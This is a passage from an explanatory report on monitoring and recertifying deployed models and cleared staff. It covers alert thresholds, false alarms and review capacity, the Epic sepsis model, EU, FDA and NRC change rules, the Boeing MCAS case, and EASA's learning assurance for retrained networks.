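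Other estimates combine old test results with the new mix of cases. One example is the earlier calculation that accuracy would fall from 93.5% to 87.5% as portable X-ray machines became more common. It assumed that accuracy on each kind of image had not changed, so the only new figure it needed was the share of portable images. For an outcome shift, the hospital can use the share of patients flagged to estimate the share who are ill. If the model that flags 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones now flags 11.6% of all patients, then (11.6% − 10%) / (90% − 10%) = 2% of patients are ill. The hospital can then calculate the share of flags that are correct, as in the summer example.

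| Estimate | New information it uses | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | The model's predicted probabilities | The model's calibration |
| Reweighting by input | The mix of inputs | Accuracy on each kind of input |
| Working back from flags | The share of patients flagged | The shares of ill and healthy patients that the model flags |

Even when the assumption holds, the new mix may be hard to measure. Priye and colleagues let their models answer only above a confidence threshold, then raised the share of out-of-scope requests to 30%. Precision dropped to 75%. Resetting the threshold using the exact new mix brought precision back to 94%, but the models then answered fewer than half of the requests. With an estimated mix, precision reached only 87%.

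An operator can't confirm any of these assumptions from unlabelled data, so some cases must be labelled. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) combines a few true answers with predictions for many unlabelled cases. In simulations of concept shift, this detected the change more often than the same tests without the extra predictions. A hospital could have radiologists check 30 randomly chosen images a day and use predictions for the unlabelled images to strengthen the test.

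## Where should alert thresholds be set?

For both cleared staff and AI models, an alert is worth raising when the expected benefit of reviewing it outweighs the effort of the review. A lower threshold catches more real problems, but the extra alerts are less likely to be real and still take up reviewers' time. The best threshold depends on how common the problem is, how much harm a delay causes, and how many alerts people can review properly.

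### Alerts about cleared staff

The Performance Accountability Council's figure of 1.13 new actionable alerts per hundred people each quarter means a heavy workload. DCSA has enrolled nearly four million people, based on the 948,000 to 984,000 contractors who make up about a quarter of the total. At the Council's rate, DCSA's reviewers would receive roughly 44,000 new actionable alerts a quarter, or 700 every working day. They also have to process alerts about incidents that someone has already reported.

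The Department of Homeland Security has reported a much larger figure of more than 500,000 alerts in one quarter of 2026, which it took 13 days on average to review (Jamison, 2026, *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting*). It rated 92% of them low risk, 6% medium and 2%, or about 10,000, high.

The department had probably counted alerts differently a few months earlier. Its slides from a March meeting, included in the Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026), show about 337,000 people enrolled and roughly 15,000 alerts in total. That is between four and five alerts per hundred people, whereas 500,000 alerts would be about 150 per hundred. The larger figure might include every record that the automated checks return, even duplicates. The March slides also give average resolution times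 of 15 to 71 days across the department's components, but because the alerts were probably counted differently, the 13-day figure does not show that reviews have become faster. Inconsistent counting is a wider problem. GAO cites an inspector general's review which found that seven intelligence organisations did not all calculate clearance processing times in the same way.

Even an alert that turns out to be harmless can cause problems while it is open. In September 2026 LaToya Coleman, a security executive at the contractor MANTECH, told the same committee that unresolved alerts had prevented some employees from moving to new positions or programmes. ClearanceJobs reports that contractors have no reliable timeline for when DCSA will resolve these cases. Some of the employees still work in trusted posts, so an alert can keep a person from a new job while the government still trusts them in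 their current one. DCSA said it has trouble reaching some people, for example because they have changed employers. Contractors suggested involving company security officers earlier, since they often have current contact details.

Alerts have also added to the backlog of investigations. The Performance Accountability Council reports that DCSA's pending cases rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 in the quarter that ended in June. Cases that followed up on alerts tripled during that quarter, from 9,000 to 27,000. That increase accounts for about a third of the overall rise, which DCSA officials blamed mostly on demand for new investigations. However, the council's main report for the same quarter gives a total of only 121,000, up from 101,000, which leaves some doubt about the follow-up figures.

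### One threat in 560 flags

Suppose that one cleared person in 10,000 is a serious threat, such as a spy, and that automated checks flag 80% of these people and 4.5% of all cleared people within a year. The first two figures are invented. The third is a quarterly rate of 1.13 alerts per hundred people multiplied by four, assuming that each alert concerns a different person.

Among a million people there are then 100 serious threats, of whom the checks flag 80. They flag 45,000 people in all, so about one flagged person in 560 is a serious threat. In symbols,

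P(threat | flag) = P(flag | threat) × P(threat) / P(flag) = 0.8 × 0.0001 / 0.045 ≈ 0.0018

A flagged person is about 18 times as likely to be a threat as a randomly chosen colleague, but the chance is still tiny because threats are rare. Catching more threats would barely raise it. If the checks flagged all 100 threats and still flagged 45,000 people in total, one flagged person in 450 would be a threat. Most of the other flags would still be valid, since they could concern real arrests or debts that matter for other reasons.

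Now suppose officials raise the threshold, so that the checks flag 2.25% of people and catch 60% of the threats. One flag in 375 is now a true threat, which looks like an improvement, but the checks miss 40 threats instead of 20. To choose between the thresholds, officials should look at the alerts on which they differ:

| Threshold | People flagged | Threats caught | Flags per threat |
|---|---|---|---|
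| Higher | 22,500 | 60 | 375 |
| Lower | 45,000 | 80 | 563 |
| Extra from lowering it | 22,500 | 20 | 1,125 |

If a review costs $200, the extra reviews cost $4.5 million and catch 20 more threats, at $225,000 each. The lower threshold is worthwhile if catching a threat prevents more than $225,000 of harm. More generally, an alert is worth reviewing if *p* × *B* > *C*, where *p* is the probability that the alert is real, *B* is the harm a review would prevent if the alert is real, and *C* is the cost of the review. *C* should include the loss to an employee who can't change jobs while an alert is open.

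*B* is smaller if reviewers make mistakes. Before the government can deny or revoke a contractor's clearance, it has to set out its case in a statement of reasons, which the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals checks. The Information Security Oversight Office's record of the March meeting says the director of the hearings office reported reviewing 1,024 statements in a year and rejecting 90 of them, about 9%, as factually or legally inaccurate even at that late stage.

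### False alarms and delay

A monitor on a model can create the same problem by testing too often. Suppose an operator tests 20 signals every hour, such as the average patient age or the share of images flagged, and each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm. In a year there would be

20 × 8,760 × 0.01 ≈ 1,750

false alarms, or almost five a day. If the model had two real declines in that time, engineers would have to find them among hundreds of alerts that meant nothing.

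To get only one false alarm a month, the operator would have to reduce the false alarm rate per test from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 14,600, which would make small declines much harder to detect. The operator could instead test once a day at the original 1% rate, which would produce 73 false alarms a year. Each test would then use a full day's data, making it better at detecting a small, lasting change, but a sudden failure could go unnoticed for up to a day.

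Statisticians describe this trade-off with the average run length, which is the average number of checks until a monitor raises an alert. It should be long when nothing has changed and short when performance has fallen. For independent tests with a 1% false-alarm rate, the average run length is 1 / 0.01 = 100 checks when nothing has changed, so a test run hourly would raise a false alarm about every four days.

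The radiologists' CUSUM chart in the previous section, which had a limit of 6, shows how the threshold affects both numbers. Here are the average run lengths for that limit and two others, if errors are independent and the total starts at zero:

| Limit | Average wait for a false alarm, at 5% errors | Average wait for a true alert, at 7% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 6 | 76 weeks | 7 weeks |
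| 9 | 256 weeks | 10 weeks |

Each step up delays detection of the decline by about three weeks but makes false alarms three or four times rarer. If a wrong answer means only that a radiologist reads an image somewhat later, the hospital might choose a limit of 9 and accept a false alarm every five years. If the hospital sends patients home based on the model's answers, six extra weeks of undetected errors could be much worse than a false alarm every five months.

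A hospital with many models would need a higher limit for each. With a limit of 6, one such chart would raise a false alarm every year and a half, so 20 would raise one about every four weeks.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic's sepsis model produced many alerts and still missed most cases. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 stays from late 2018 and 2019 at the University of Michigan's hospital, which switched off the model's alerts in April 2020. Its AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83.

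Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, or about 7%. At a threshold of 6, which was within the range Epic recommended, the model would have flagged 6,971 stays, or 18%. Only 843 of these were sepsis cases, so the model would have missed 67% of the patients' sepsis cases. Even if staff received only one alert per stay, only about one alert in eight would have been correct.

Doctors would also have learned nothing new from many of the correct flags. Only 183 of the 843 patients had not received antibiotics in good time, so staff would have had to review about 38 flagged patients for each one whose treatment an alert might have sped up. That might still be worthwhile, because sepsis kills quickly and a review may take only a few minutes. But reviewing the other 37 would leave staff less time to care for other patients.

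Epic objected that the study had left out the tuning hospitals are supposed to do before using the model. A different threshold would have changed the number of alerts but not the model's weak ranking. Raising it would have reduced the number of flags but missed more than the 67% of cases missed in the study, while lowering it would have caught more cases but flagged more than the 18% of stays flagged in the study.

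The health news site STAT reported in October 2022 that Epic had since overhauled the model, changed its definition of when sepsis begins, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. The figures from 2018 and 2019 are therefore poor evidence about the current version. A hospital would need to test its own trained copy at the threshold it intends to use.

Frequent false alarms can also cause alert fatigue, in which people pay less attention to every alert, including the correct ones. A lower threshold can therefore reduce the number of patients who get help. In a hypothetical example, a model catches 60% of sepsis cases at a high threshold and nurses act on 90% of its correct alerts, so they respond to 54% of all cases. At a lower threshold the model catches 80% of cases, but there are so many alerts that nurses act on only half of the correct ones, so they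 respond to just 40% of cases. Hospitals should therefore measure how staff respond to alerts as well as how accurate the alerts are.

### Risk tiers, second signals and review capacity

Reviewing the most serious alerts first may be one way to reduce the burden. Homeland Security could use its ratings to handle its 10,000 high-risk alerts before the other 490,000. DCSA similarly proposes in its strategic plan to route work by risk and cut low-value manual effort, while people continue to make every trust decision.

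Sorting alerts by risk works only if the ratings are accurate. If one in a thousand of the department's 460,000 low-risk alerts concerned something serious, 460 serious cases would be at the back of the queue. Reviewers could estimate that number by fully examining a random sample of low-risk alerts. The department should also report review times for each tier, because an overall average can hide long delays in the smallest tier. If high-risk alerts took 60 days and all the others took 12, the average would still be 13 days.

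Another approach is to wait for a second alert before calling anyone. If the operator with 20 hourly tests acted only when the same test raised an alert twice in a row, and each hour's data were independent, false alarms would fall from 1,750 a year to about 18. In practice they would fall by less, because the cause of a false alarm in one hour often persists into the next. A real decline would also have to trigger the test twice, and if each test had an 80% chance of detecting it, the chance of two alerts in the first two hours would be 64%. Waiting for a second alert therefore suits a slow decline that will still be present the next day better than a fault that could do serious harm within the hour.

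Two different signals can help more than one repeated signal, provided they don't fail for the same reason. A rise in labelled errors and a radiologist's complaint are largely independent evidence, whereas a single software update could set off two monitors that both measure image brightness.

The operator could also start with the number of alerts that staff can review properly, and set the threshold to produce slightly fewer. Some slack is necessary because alerts arrive irregularly. In the simplest queueing model, with one reviewer and random arrivals and review times, the average time from an alert's arrival to the end of its review is

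review time / (1 − share of time the reviewer is busy)

If reviews take an hour on average, the average time from an alert's arrival to the end of its review is 5 hours when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time and 20 hours when the reviewer is busy 95% of the time. If alerts arrive faster than the reviewer can handle them, the queue grows without limit.

Past averages can understate how long reviews will take once only the difficult cases remain. The Department of Energy now runs a full reinvestigation only when it can't resolve an alert or a self-report. According to the Information Security Oversight Office, the department's representative said at the March meeting that this was largely why its reinvestigations were taking longer.

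Setting the threshold to fit reviewing capacity keeps the workload manageable, but the budget then determines how many problems go unnoticed. This approach works worst in a crisis, when real problems become more common and the threshold has to rise to keep the number of alerts steady. A safer approach would be to treat capacity as a temporary limit and regularly review a sample of cases just below the threshold. If the benefit of reviewing those cases exceeds the cost, the operator needs more reviewers. If a model can harm people quickly, the operator might have to set the threshold according to that harm and secure enough reviewers before deployment.

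One objection to all of these remedies is that alerts that mean little individually may reveal a pattern together. One employee's late loan payment is minor, but late payments by 30 employees of the same contractor might mean that it has stopped paying wages. An hour of unusually dark X-rays could be chance, but small changes in brightness, contrast and image size that all began on the same morning suggest a new machine or a software update. An operator who raised every threshold would lose this information.

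The operator can set a low threshold for recording an alert and a higher one for calling a person, which keeps the information without requiring anyone to review each alert. The operator can then also monitor the weekly count of recorded alerts. With 20 tests run every hour and a 1% false-alarm rate, about 34 alerts a week are normal, and if the tests are independent the count would usually be between 22 and 46. A week with 70 would deserve attention even if no single alert did. Real signals tend to move together, so the operator should set the limit for this count from several months of the system's own history.

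## Which events should trigger recertification?

An operator should consider recertifying a model after any event that could stop the original test evidence from applying, and the kind of event should determine how much to retest. Existing rules for AI products, medical devices and nuclear reactors mostly cover changes that people make to a system, but triggers for deployed models also have to cover changes in the world around them.

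### Substantial modification in the EU

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system, such as one that ranks job applicants, must pass a conformity assessment before anyone sells it or puts it into service. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that a later change is a "substantial modification" if it was not foreseen or planned for in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The modified system then counts as a new one and needs a new assessment. A customer who makes such a change takes on the provider's legal duties.

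*Recital 128*, in the preamble to the EU AI Act, gives a new operating system and a new software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance. It exempts changes in systems that keep learning in use if the provider determined those changes in advance and the first assessment covered them.

Schnurr imagines a retailer that uses a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer starts using it for internal promotions, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of video recordings, the modification is probably substantial. The answer is less clear if the retailer only retrains the model on the past year's applications or lowers the cut-off for the shortlist. If the vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer one, the answer depends partly on whether the first assessment anticipated the change. Providers therefore have a reason to describe future changes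 broadly, and *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the description must be.

In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on these questions. The high-risk rules do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

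### Change control plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve future changes to an AI medical device when it approves the device, if the maker submits a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan have three parts. A description of modifications lists the specific changes. A modification protocol explains how the maker will develop, test and release each change, with pass marks set in advance. An impact assessment weighs the changes' benefits and risks.

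An earlier version of the guidance, which FDA issued in December 2024, gives examples of suitable changes. A maker might retrain the model on new data of the same kind, accept images from another make of scanner, or adapt the model to a subgroup of the original patients. A maker that follows the protocol can release these changes without a new submission. It has to compare each update with both the original device and the latest version, and it can't release an update that fails.

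A plan cannot cover changes to the device's intended use, and usually cannot cover changes to which patients or conditions the device is for, because the FDA finds it hard to judge such changes in advance. Changing the plan itself also generally requires a new submission. For the X-ray model in earlier sections, a plan could cover retraining on images from portable machines, but not sending patients home on the model's advice.

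Few makers of AI medical devices have used predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). Researchers found them for only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4% (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). The researchers did not identify why so few makers used them.

One plan allowed a large change to Fibresolve, which helps doctors recognise a lung-scarring disease on CT scans. The developers added a second neural network and three new inputs: age, sex and a measure of lung capacity. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, tested both versions on the same 300 patients, and the new one stayed within a preset limit on how much worse it could perform. The versions disagreed on only about 10 patients, and the published results imply that the new version was right about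 eight of them. The test supports replacing the old version, but it is weaker evidence of how well either version works on patients today, because its patients came from registries and trials that collected data between 2005 and 2018.

### Changes at nuclear reactors

American reactor operators can make many changes without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) first. Under the rule known as 10 CFR 50.59, set out in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, they need a licence amendment if a change affects the technical specifications in the licence or meets any of eight criteria. The criteria cover changes that would:

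- cause more than a minimal increase in how often a known type of accident occurs, how likely important equipment is to malfunction, or how serious the consequences of either would be (four criteria);
- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result (two criteria);
- exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that contain radioactive material;
- depart from the methods that the plant's safety report used to evaluate safety.

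If none of these applies, the operator can go ahead, but it has to write down why and send the NRC a summary of its changes at least every two years.

Most of the criteria have an equivalent for a model, such as more frequent errors, more harmful errors or a new kind of error. The criterion on evaluation methods is easy to overlook, but a new way of deciding which answers are correct should also trigger a review. If the hospital stops confirming pneumonia with laboratory tests and starts treating a radiologist's opinion as the correct answer, the model's measured accuracy could rise even though the model has not improved.

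### The 30% limit

A fixed numerical trigger would be easier to apply than a phrase like "more than minimal". Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*, propose one for airborne software whose failure would have only minor effects on the aircraft. Their test case is a model that identifies military and civilian vehicles from the air. They would recertify it if its accuracy fell below a set threshold, its operating conditions changed in a major way, engineers changed how it handles uncertain cases, or its "dataset distribution or model architecture" changed by more than 30%.

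Sridhar and colleagues don't derive the 30%, and it isn't clear what the percentage measures. For architecture, it could refer to the number of layers or parameters, but neither reliably predicts how much the model's behaviour will change. For example, Fibresolve gained a second network and still gave the same answer for about 97% of patients.

For data, suppose the 30% refers to the share of inputs that come from a new source. The effect on accuracy is then

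fall in accuracy = increase in the new source's share × (accuracy on old source − accuracy on new source)

The X-ray model was 15 points less accurate on images from portable machines, so if the share of those images rises by 30 percentage points, overall accuracy falls by 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 points. An operator who can tolerate a fall of only 2 points should act when the share has risen by about 13 points. If a new type of vehicle made up 5% of images and the airborne model always got it wrong, overall accuracy could fall by nearly 5 points.

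A numerical trigger therefore needs to be based on how much harm is tolerable. The NRC's July 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, takes this approach. It would let operators show that a change increases risk only minimally by calculating its effect on the frequency of reactor core damage and of large early releases of radioactive material. Operators would still have to maintain safety margins and backup protections.

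### A table of triggers

None of these three rules would require a new approval just because a vaccine and a new virus had changed what a hazy X-ray means, since nobody would have modified the device. The AI Act separately requires monitoring of systems in use, and an FDA plan can make drift a reason to retrain. For a deployed model, a single list of all the triggers would be simpler.

The retest can be smaller than the original test. Schnurr notes that the EU's guide to product rules does not require makers to repeat tests on aspects that a modification leaves unaffected. Engineers use change impact analysis to identify those aspects. The table lists the minimum that each event should require.

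| Event | How the operator finds out | Least retest |
|---|---|---|
| New weights, for example after retraining | The developer reports it | Run the new, previous and certified versions on the same recent labelled cases, and check important groups separately |
| New data source or sensor | Whoever installs it reports it | Test labelled cases from the new source before relying on them |
| Changed software around the model | The engineer reports it | Run stored inputs through the whole system, then use labelled cases to test whatever now behaves differently |
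| New use or setting | The manager responsible reports it | Certify the system again for that use, with cases from the new setting |
| Sustained drift | A monitor raises repeated alerts, or staff notice | Look for the cause, and label a random sample large enough to detect the smallest unacceptable decline |
| Serious incident | Staff or patients report it | Reproduce the failure and test similar cases, restricting use in the meantime |
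| Supplier's unannounced update | Answers to a fixed set of inputs change | Do the retest for new weights |
| Expiry of time | The certificate has an end date | Carry out a full revalidation on fresh cases, even if no monitor has raised an alert |

### A hosted model replaced under the same name

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to flag urgent referral letters. The model runs on the supplier's computers, and the supplier replaces it with a newer one under the same name. The hospital would not learn of the change through its own reporting rules or an input monitor. Schnurr finds that the AI Act mostly does not specify how companies should notify each other of such changes.

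The hospital could find out by sending the model the same 200 stored letters every night. Language models can answer the same question differently from day to day, so the hospital first has to measure the normal variation. If about four answers usually change and 30 change one morning, it should assume the supplier has changed something. This check would often miss a change that affects only rare letters. If the new model treats one letter in 100 differently, the 200 stored letters would contain two such letters on average, and two extra changes would be hard to distinguish from normal variation.

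The hospital also can't tell whether the supplier changed the model's weights, a safety filter or a hidden instruction, so it doesn't know whether to do the retest for new weights or the lighter one for changed software. It should choose the more demanding retest, but this compares the new version with the certified one, which the supplier may have withdrawn. In that case, the hospital can make the comparison only if it saved the certified version's answers to a set of labelled letters.

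A test of a modified model should compare its individual answers with the previous version's, as well as overall accuracy. Suppose a hospital retests a model on 200 patient cases after an update and 30 answers change, with 15 errors corrected and 15 introduced. Accuracy is the same, but the errors now affect different patients. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre describes both comparisons in a report on when a modified general-purpose model should count as a new one.

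Even a good retest starts only after the new model has begun sorting patients' letters. A better contract would require a dated version that stays fixed, notice of any replacement, and a period when both versions are available. If the supplier won't agree to these terms, the hospital should use the model only for work that staff can take over at short notice.

### Many small changes

If a hospital accepts any update that is at most half a percentage point less accurate than the previous version, a model certified at 95% could fall to 92% after six updates that each passed. The FDA's guidance guards against this by also requiring a comparison with the original device. The reactor rule has no such protection, because operators compare each change with a safety report that already includes earlier changes, and the rule sets no limit on the total increase in risk. Schnurr suggests that regulators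 could periodically reassess whether a series of small updates adds up to a substantial modification, but acknowledges that this would raise compliance costs.

An operator can find the most that updates could have changed a system's accuracy without any labels. It keeps a working copy of the whole certified system, runs it alongside the current one on recent inputs, and counts how often their answers differ. The difference in accuracy can't be larger than the share of cases on which they disagree, since both are equally right or wrong on the rest. If the operator tolerates a fall of 2 points and the two systems disagree on 1.5% of cases, the updates can't have lowered accuracy on those inputs by more than the operator tolerates. If they disagree on more than 2%, the operator needs labels to find out whether the current system is better or worse. Unlike the 30% limit, this 2% trigger is based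 on the fall in accuracy that the operator tolerates.

The operator should also check important groups separately. If all the disagreements fell within a group that makes up 6% of patients, the systems would disagree on a quarter of that group. The method also can't detect a decline that affects both systems equally, such as the one caused by the vaccine and the new virus, so drift still needs its own trigger.

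A small change to one system can also cause problems in another that uses its output. Schnurr describes a hospital where one vendor's model estimates patients' risk before surgery, and another vendor's alarm uses that estimate to decide how closely to watch them afterwards. The first vendor recalibrates its model under an approved plan and makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm may then perform worse, because its makers tested it with the old risk scores. The hospital should treat the recalibrated score as a new data source for the alarm and retest it.

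### Triggers that deter repairs

A trigger can also be too sensitive. Before 1999, reactor operators needed approval for a change if the probability of an accident "may be increased". NRC (1998) proposed relaxing this wording, and the final rule allowed minimal increases. The rule remained strict about changes to evaluation methods, and the NRC now says this strictness can discourage operators from adopting better analytical tools. Its 2026 proposal would let operators change methods without prior approval if they follow an approved programme for checking the new ones.

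Schnurr similarly warns that companies might avoid improving their AI systems if too many updates required a new assessment. Apple and Microsoft were among the companies that gave support or input to the series that included Schnurr's paper, and they would benefit from lighter rules. But the concern is reasonable, because delaying a repair can do more harm than releasing it after a short test.

For example, suppose a fault makes the X-ray model miss two extra pneumonia cases a week. Engineers have a repair, but a full revalidation takes 12 weeks, during which the model would miss 24 more cases. A short test takes one week, so the model would miss only two more cases before the repair is released. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the repair has a flaw the short test doesn't detect, which would cause five missed cases a week until the full revalidation ends 11 weeks later. That adds 0.05 ×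 55 ≈ 3 missed cases on average, for a total of about 5 instead of 24. Releasing the repair early would be the better choice unless the chance of such a flaw were above 40%.

The hospital could therefore approve the repair temporarily after the short test and continue the full revalidation while the repaired model is in use. The temporary approval should expire after 12 weeks unless the model has passed the full revalidation, so that the hospital can't put it off indefinitely.

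## How is changed aircraft software recertified?

When a manufacturer changes conventional aircraft software, it can keep most of its earlier test evidence if it shows which parts the change affects. It can show this because every piece of code traces to a written requirement. A retrained neural network has no such links, so its developers have to repeat much more of the original work.

### Tracing a small change under DO-178C

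DO-178C is a 2011 standard for airborne software that both the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept. Developers write high-level requirements for what the software must do, then break these into more detailed ones. They write code to meet each detailed requirement, test it, and record which requirement each piece of code and each test belongs to.

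The amount of work depends on the worst effect a failure could have on the aircraft:

| Worst effect of a failure | Level | Objectives to meet | Code that the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 71 | Every condition, shown to affect the decision it belongs to |
| Hazardous | B | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| Major | C | 62 | Every statement |
| Minor | D | 26 | No set amount |
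| None | E | 0 | No set amount |

Suppose a Level C program sounds a chime when an aircraft comes within 1,000 feet of the altitude the pilot selected, and the manufacturer wants to change that distance to 900 feet. The recorded links connect the high-level requirement to one detailed requirement, one number in the code and eight of the program's 3,000 tests. Engineers change the number, update the eight tests and run them again.

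Change impact analysis must also cover effects that the links don't show. New code might use too much memory, delay another task or alter a value that other functions read. If a landing-gear warning uses the same 1,000-foot number, engineers have to rerun the warning's tests too. If they find no such effects, the other 2,992 results still count. A new compiler, which translates the code for the aircraft's computer, would invalidate far more of the evidence because it could alter any part of the program.

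The analysis is only as good as the recorded links, and Sridhar and colleagues note that tracing requirements to code is often difficult.

### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

A change can also be dangerous even when the code meets every requirement. MCAS was software on the Boeing 737 MAX that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. Boeing first designed it for steep turns at high speed. That version activated only if the aircraft was both pitched too steeply into the airflow and under high g-forces, and it could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time.

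In March 2016, late in development, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where the tail has to move further to have the same effect. Boeing raised the limit on that movement to 2.5 degrees and dropped the g-force condition, so one faulty sensor could activate the system. MCAS could also activate again five seconds after the pilots counteracted it. Faulty sensor readings set it off repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

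Indonesia's accident investigators found in their 2019 report on the Lion Air crash that Boeing had classed an unintended MCAS movement in normal flight as "major". That rating did not require the detailed failure analyses that "hazardous" or "catastrophic" would have. Boeing kept the rating when it more than quadrupled the limit on how far MCAS could move the stabilizer. It had assumed that pilots would respond within seconds, but according to a 2020 report by the House Transportation Committee, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and described the result as catastrophic.

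The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA any certification documents detailing the change. FAA flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the staff who approved pilot training told the inspector general they had not. A 2019 review by aviation authorities from several countries found that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, and that the certification documents contained no evaluation of the system as a whole.

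Tracing requirements to code would not have prevented this, because the code met Boeing's requirements. A change impact analysis should therefore determine whether a failure would now do more harm before identifying which tests to rerun. The same applies when the hospital starts sending patients home on the X-ray model's advice.

### Why a retrained network is different

Training automatically sets the thousands or millions of numbers, called weights, that a neural network uses to calculate its answers. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, explains that designers can't trace these weights to higher-level requirements. Measuring how much of the network the tests exercise doesn't help either. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons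 to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

A small change in the training data can also affect answers to unrelated inputs. This happens even with a straight line. Suppose engineers fit a line to measurements of 0, 1 and 2 at *x* = 0, 1 and 2, then discover that the last measurement should have been 5 and fit the line again. The prediction at *x* = 2 rises from 2 to 4.5. The predictions at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 also change, from 0 to −0.5 and from 1 to 2, although the measurements at those points are the same as before.

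Inputs to a neural network share weights in a similar way. After one small training step on a new example *z*, the answer to another input *x* changes by about

Δf(*x*) ≈ −η ∇f(*x*) · ∇L(*z*)

where η is the size of the step, ∇f(*x*) lists how much the answer to *x* depends on each weight, and ∇L(*z*) lists how much the error on *z* depends on each weight. If the two depend on any of the same weights, the answer to *x* will usually change. Most answers may hardly move, but engineers can't tell from the new data which of 3,000 tests they could safely skip.

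### EASA's learning assurance

EASA's response is a method called learning assurance, in which developers provide evidence about the data and the training as well as the finished software. EASA set it out in a concept paper whose second issue appeared in March 2024. The paper is guidance, not law, and covers systems that assist or work with a person. For a camera system that helps pilots find a runway, the steps would be roughly as follows:

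1. Developers define the operating conditions, such as ranges for visibility, brightness and camera blur. They also set requirements for the data, including its accuracy, its origin and whether it will still apply when the system is in use.
2. They collect and label images, then divide them into separate sets for training, for choosing between models and for the final test. They check that the images cover the operating conditions.
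3. They train the model, record how they did it and estimate how much worse it could perform in service than in development.
4. They verify the trained model on the test set, and check how it handles noise, extreme cases, inputs outside its operating conditions and inputs designed to mislead it.
5. They freeze the weights, convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer, and verify that the converted version still performs as required.
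6. In service, the system records data so that the developer can monitor its performance and detect drift, and investigators can study accidents.

Checking coverage in step 2 can take a lot of data. One method EASA suggests is to divide the range of each condition into parts and count the examples for each combination. Six conditions divided into five parts each give 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations that each need examples.

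The estimate in step 3 is difficult too. EASA gives a formula from statistical theory for the largest likely gap between a model's error rate on its training data and its error rate in use:

gap < √[(*d* × log(2*n*/*d*) + log(1/δ)) / *n*]

Here *n* is the number of training examples, *d* measures the complexity of the patterns this type of model can fit, and δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. If *n* is a million, *d* is 10,000 and δ is 5%, the limit is 23 percentage points. A model that was wrong on 1% of its training data could be wrong on up to 24% of cases in use, which is too weak a guarantee to be useful. EASA acknowledges that the limits for large models are often too loose unless developers have an unreasonable amount of data.

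A separate test set gives a much tighter limit. With 10,000 independent test images, a standard formula, √[log(1/δ) / (2*n*)], limits the gap to 1.2 points, however complex the model is. But this holds only if the developers have not used the test images to improve the model and the images resemble those it will process in service. EASA warns that developers may need a new test set if they correct the data or the training after a poor test result. Retraining can therefore require collecting and labelling thousands of new cases.

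### Which steps to repeat after a change

EASA's paper lists which learning assurance objectives apply again after four kinds of change:

| Change | Example | New data | Training and its verification | Implementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New place | A function approved for one airport moves to another | Yes, for the differences | Mostly repeated | Mostly repeated |
| New function | A model that detects aircraft must also detect drones | Yes | Repeated | Repeated |
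| New development tools | Developers adopt a newer version of their training software | No | Repeated | Repeated |
| New computer on the aircraft | The same model runs on different hardware | No | Earlier evidence stands | Repeated |

The last row is closest to conventional change impact analysis. Since the trained model stays the same, the manufacturer can keep its evidence about the data and the training and check only whether the model still behaves correctly on the new computer.

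The list omits the most common reason to retrain a model, which is to keep it accurate at the same task with newer data. The closest case in the paper is transfer learning, in which developers train an existing model further for a new or adapted task. EASA expects them to repeat the data work, the training objectives and the implementation checks, with a few possible exceptions. If the same applied to routine retraining, a manufacturer that added 500 recent runway images to a set of 100,000 would have to repeat nearly all of this work.

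The objectives for these changes also call for checking the new version against its requirements, not against the version it replaces. A retrained model could therefore meet every requirement and still miss some runways that the old one recognised. The next section discusses statistical tests that compare two versions.

### Fixed and still-learning systems

The FAA separates "learned" AI, whose weights stay fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in service. A manufacturer can use flight data to train an improved version of a learned system, but the new version must go through safety assurance before anyone flies with it. The FAA recognises that this limits how often manufacturers can update a model. Its roadmap calls for methods proportionate to each revision but doesn't provide them, leaving open how much testing a small retraining needs.

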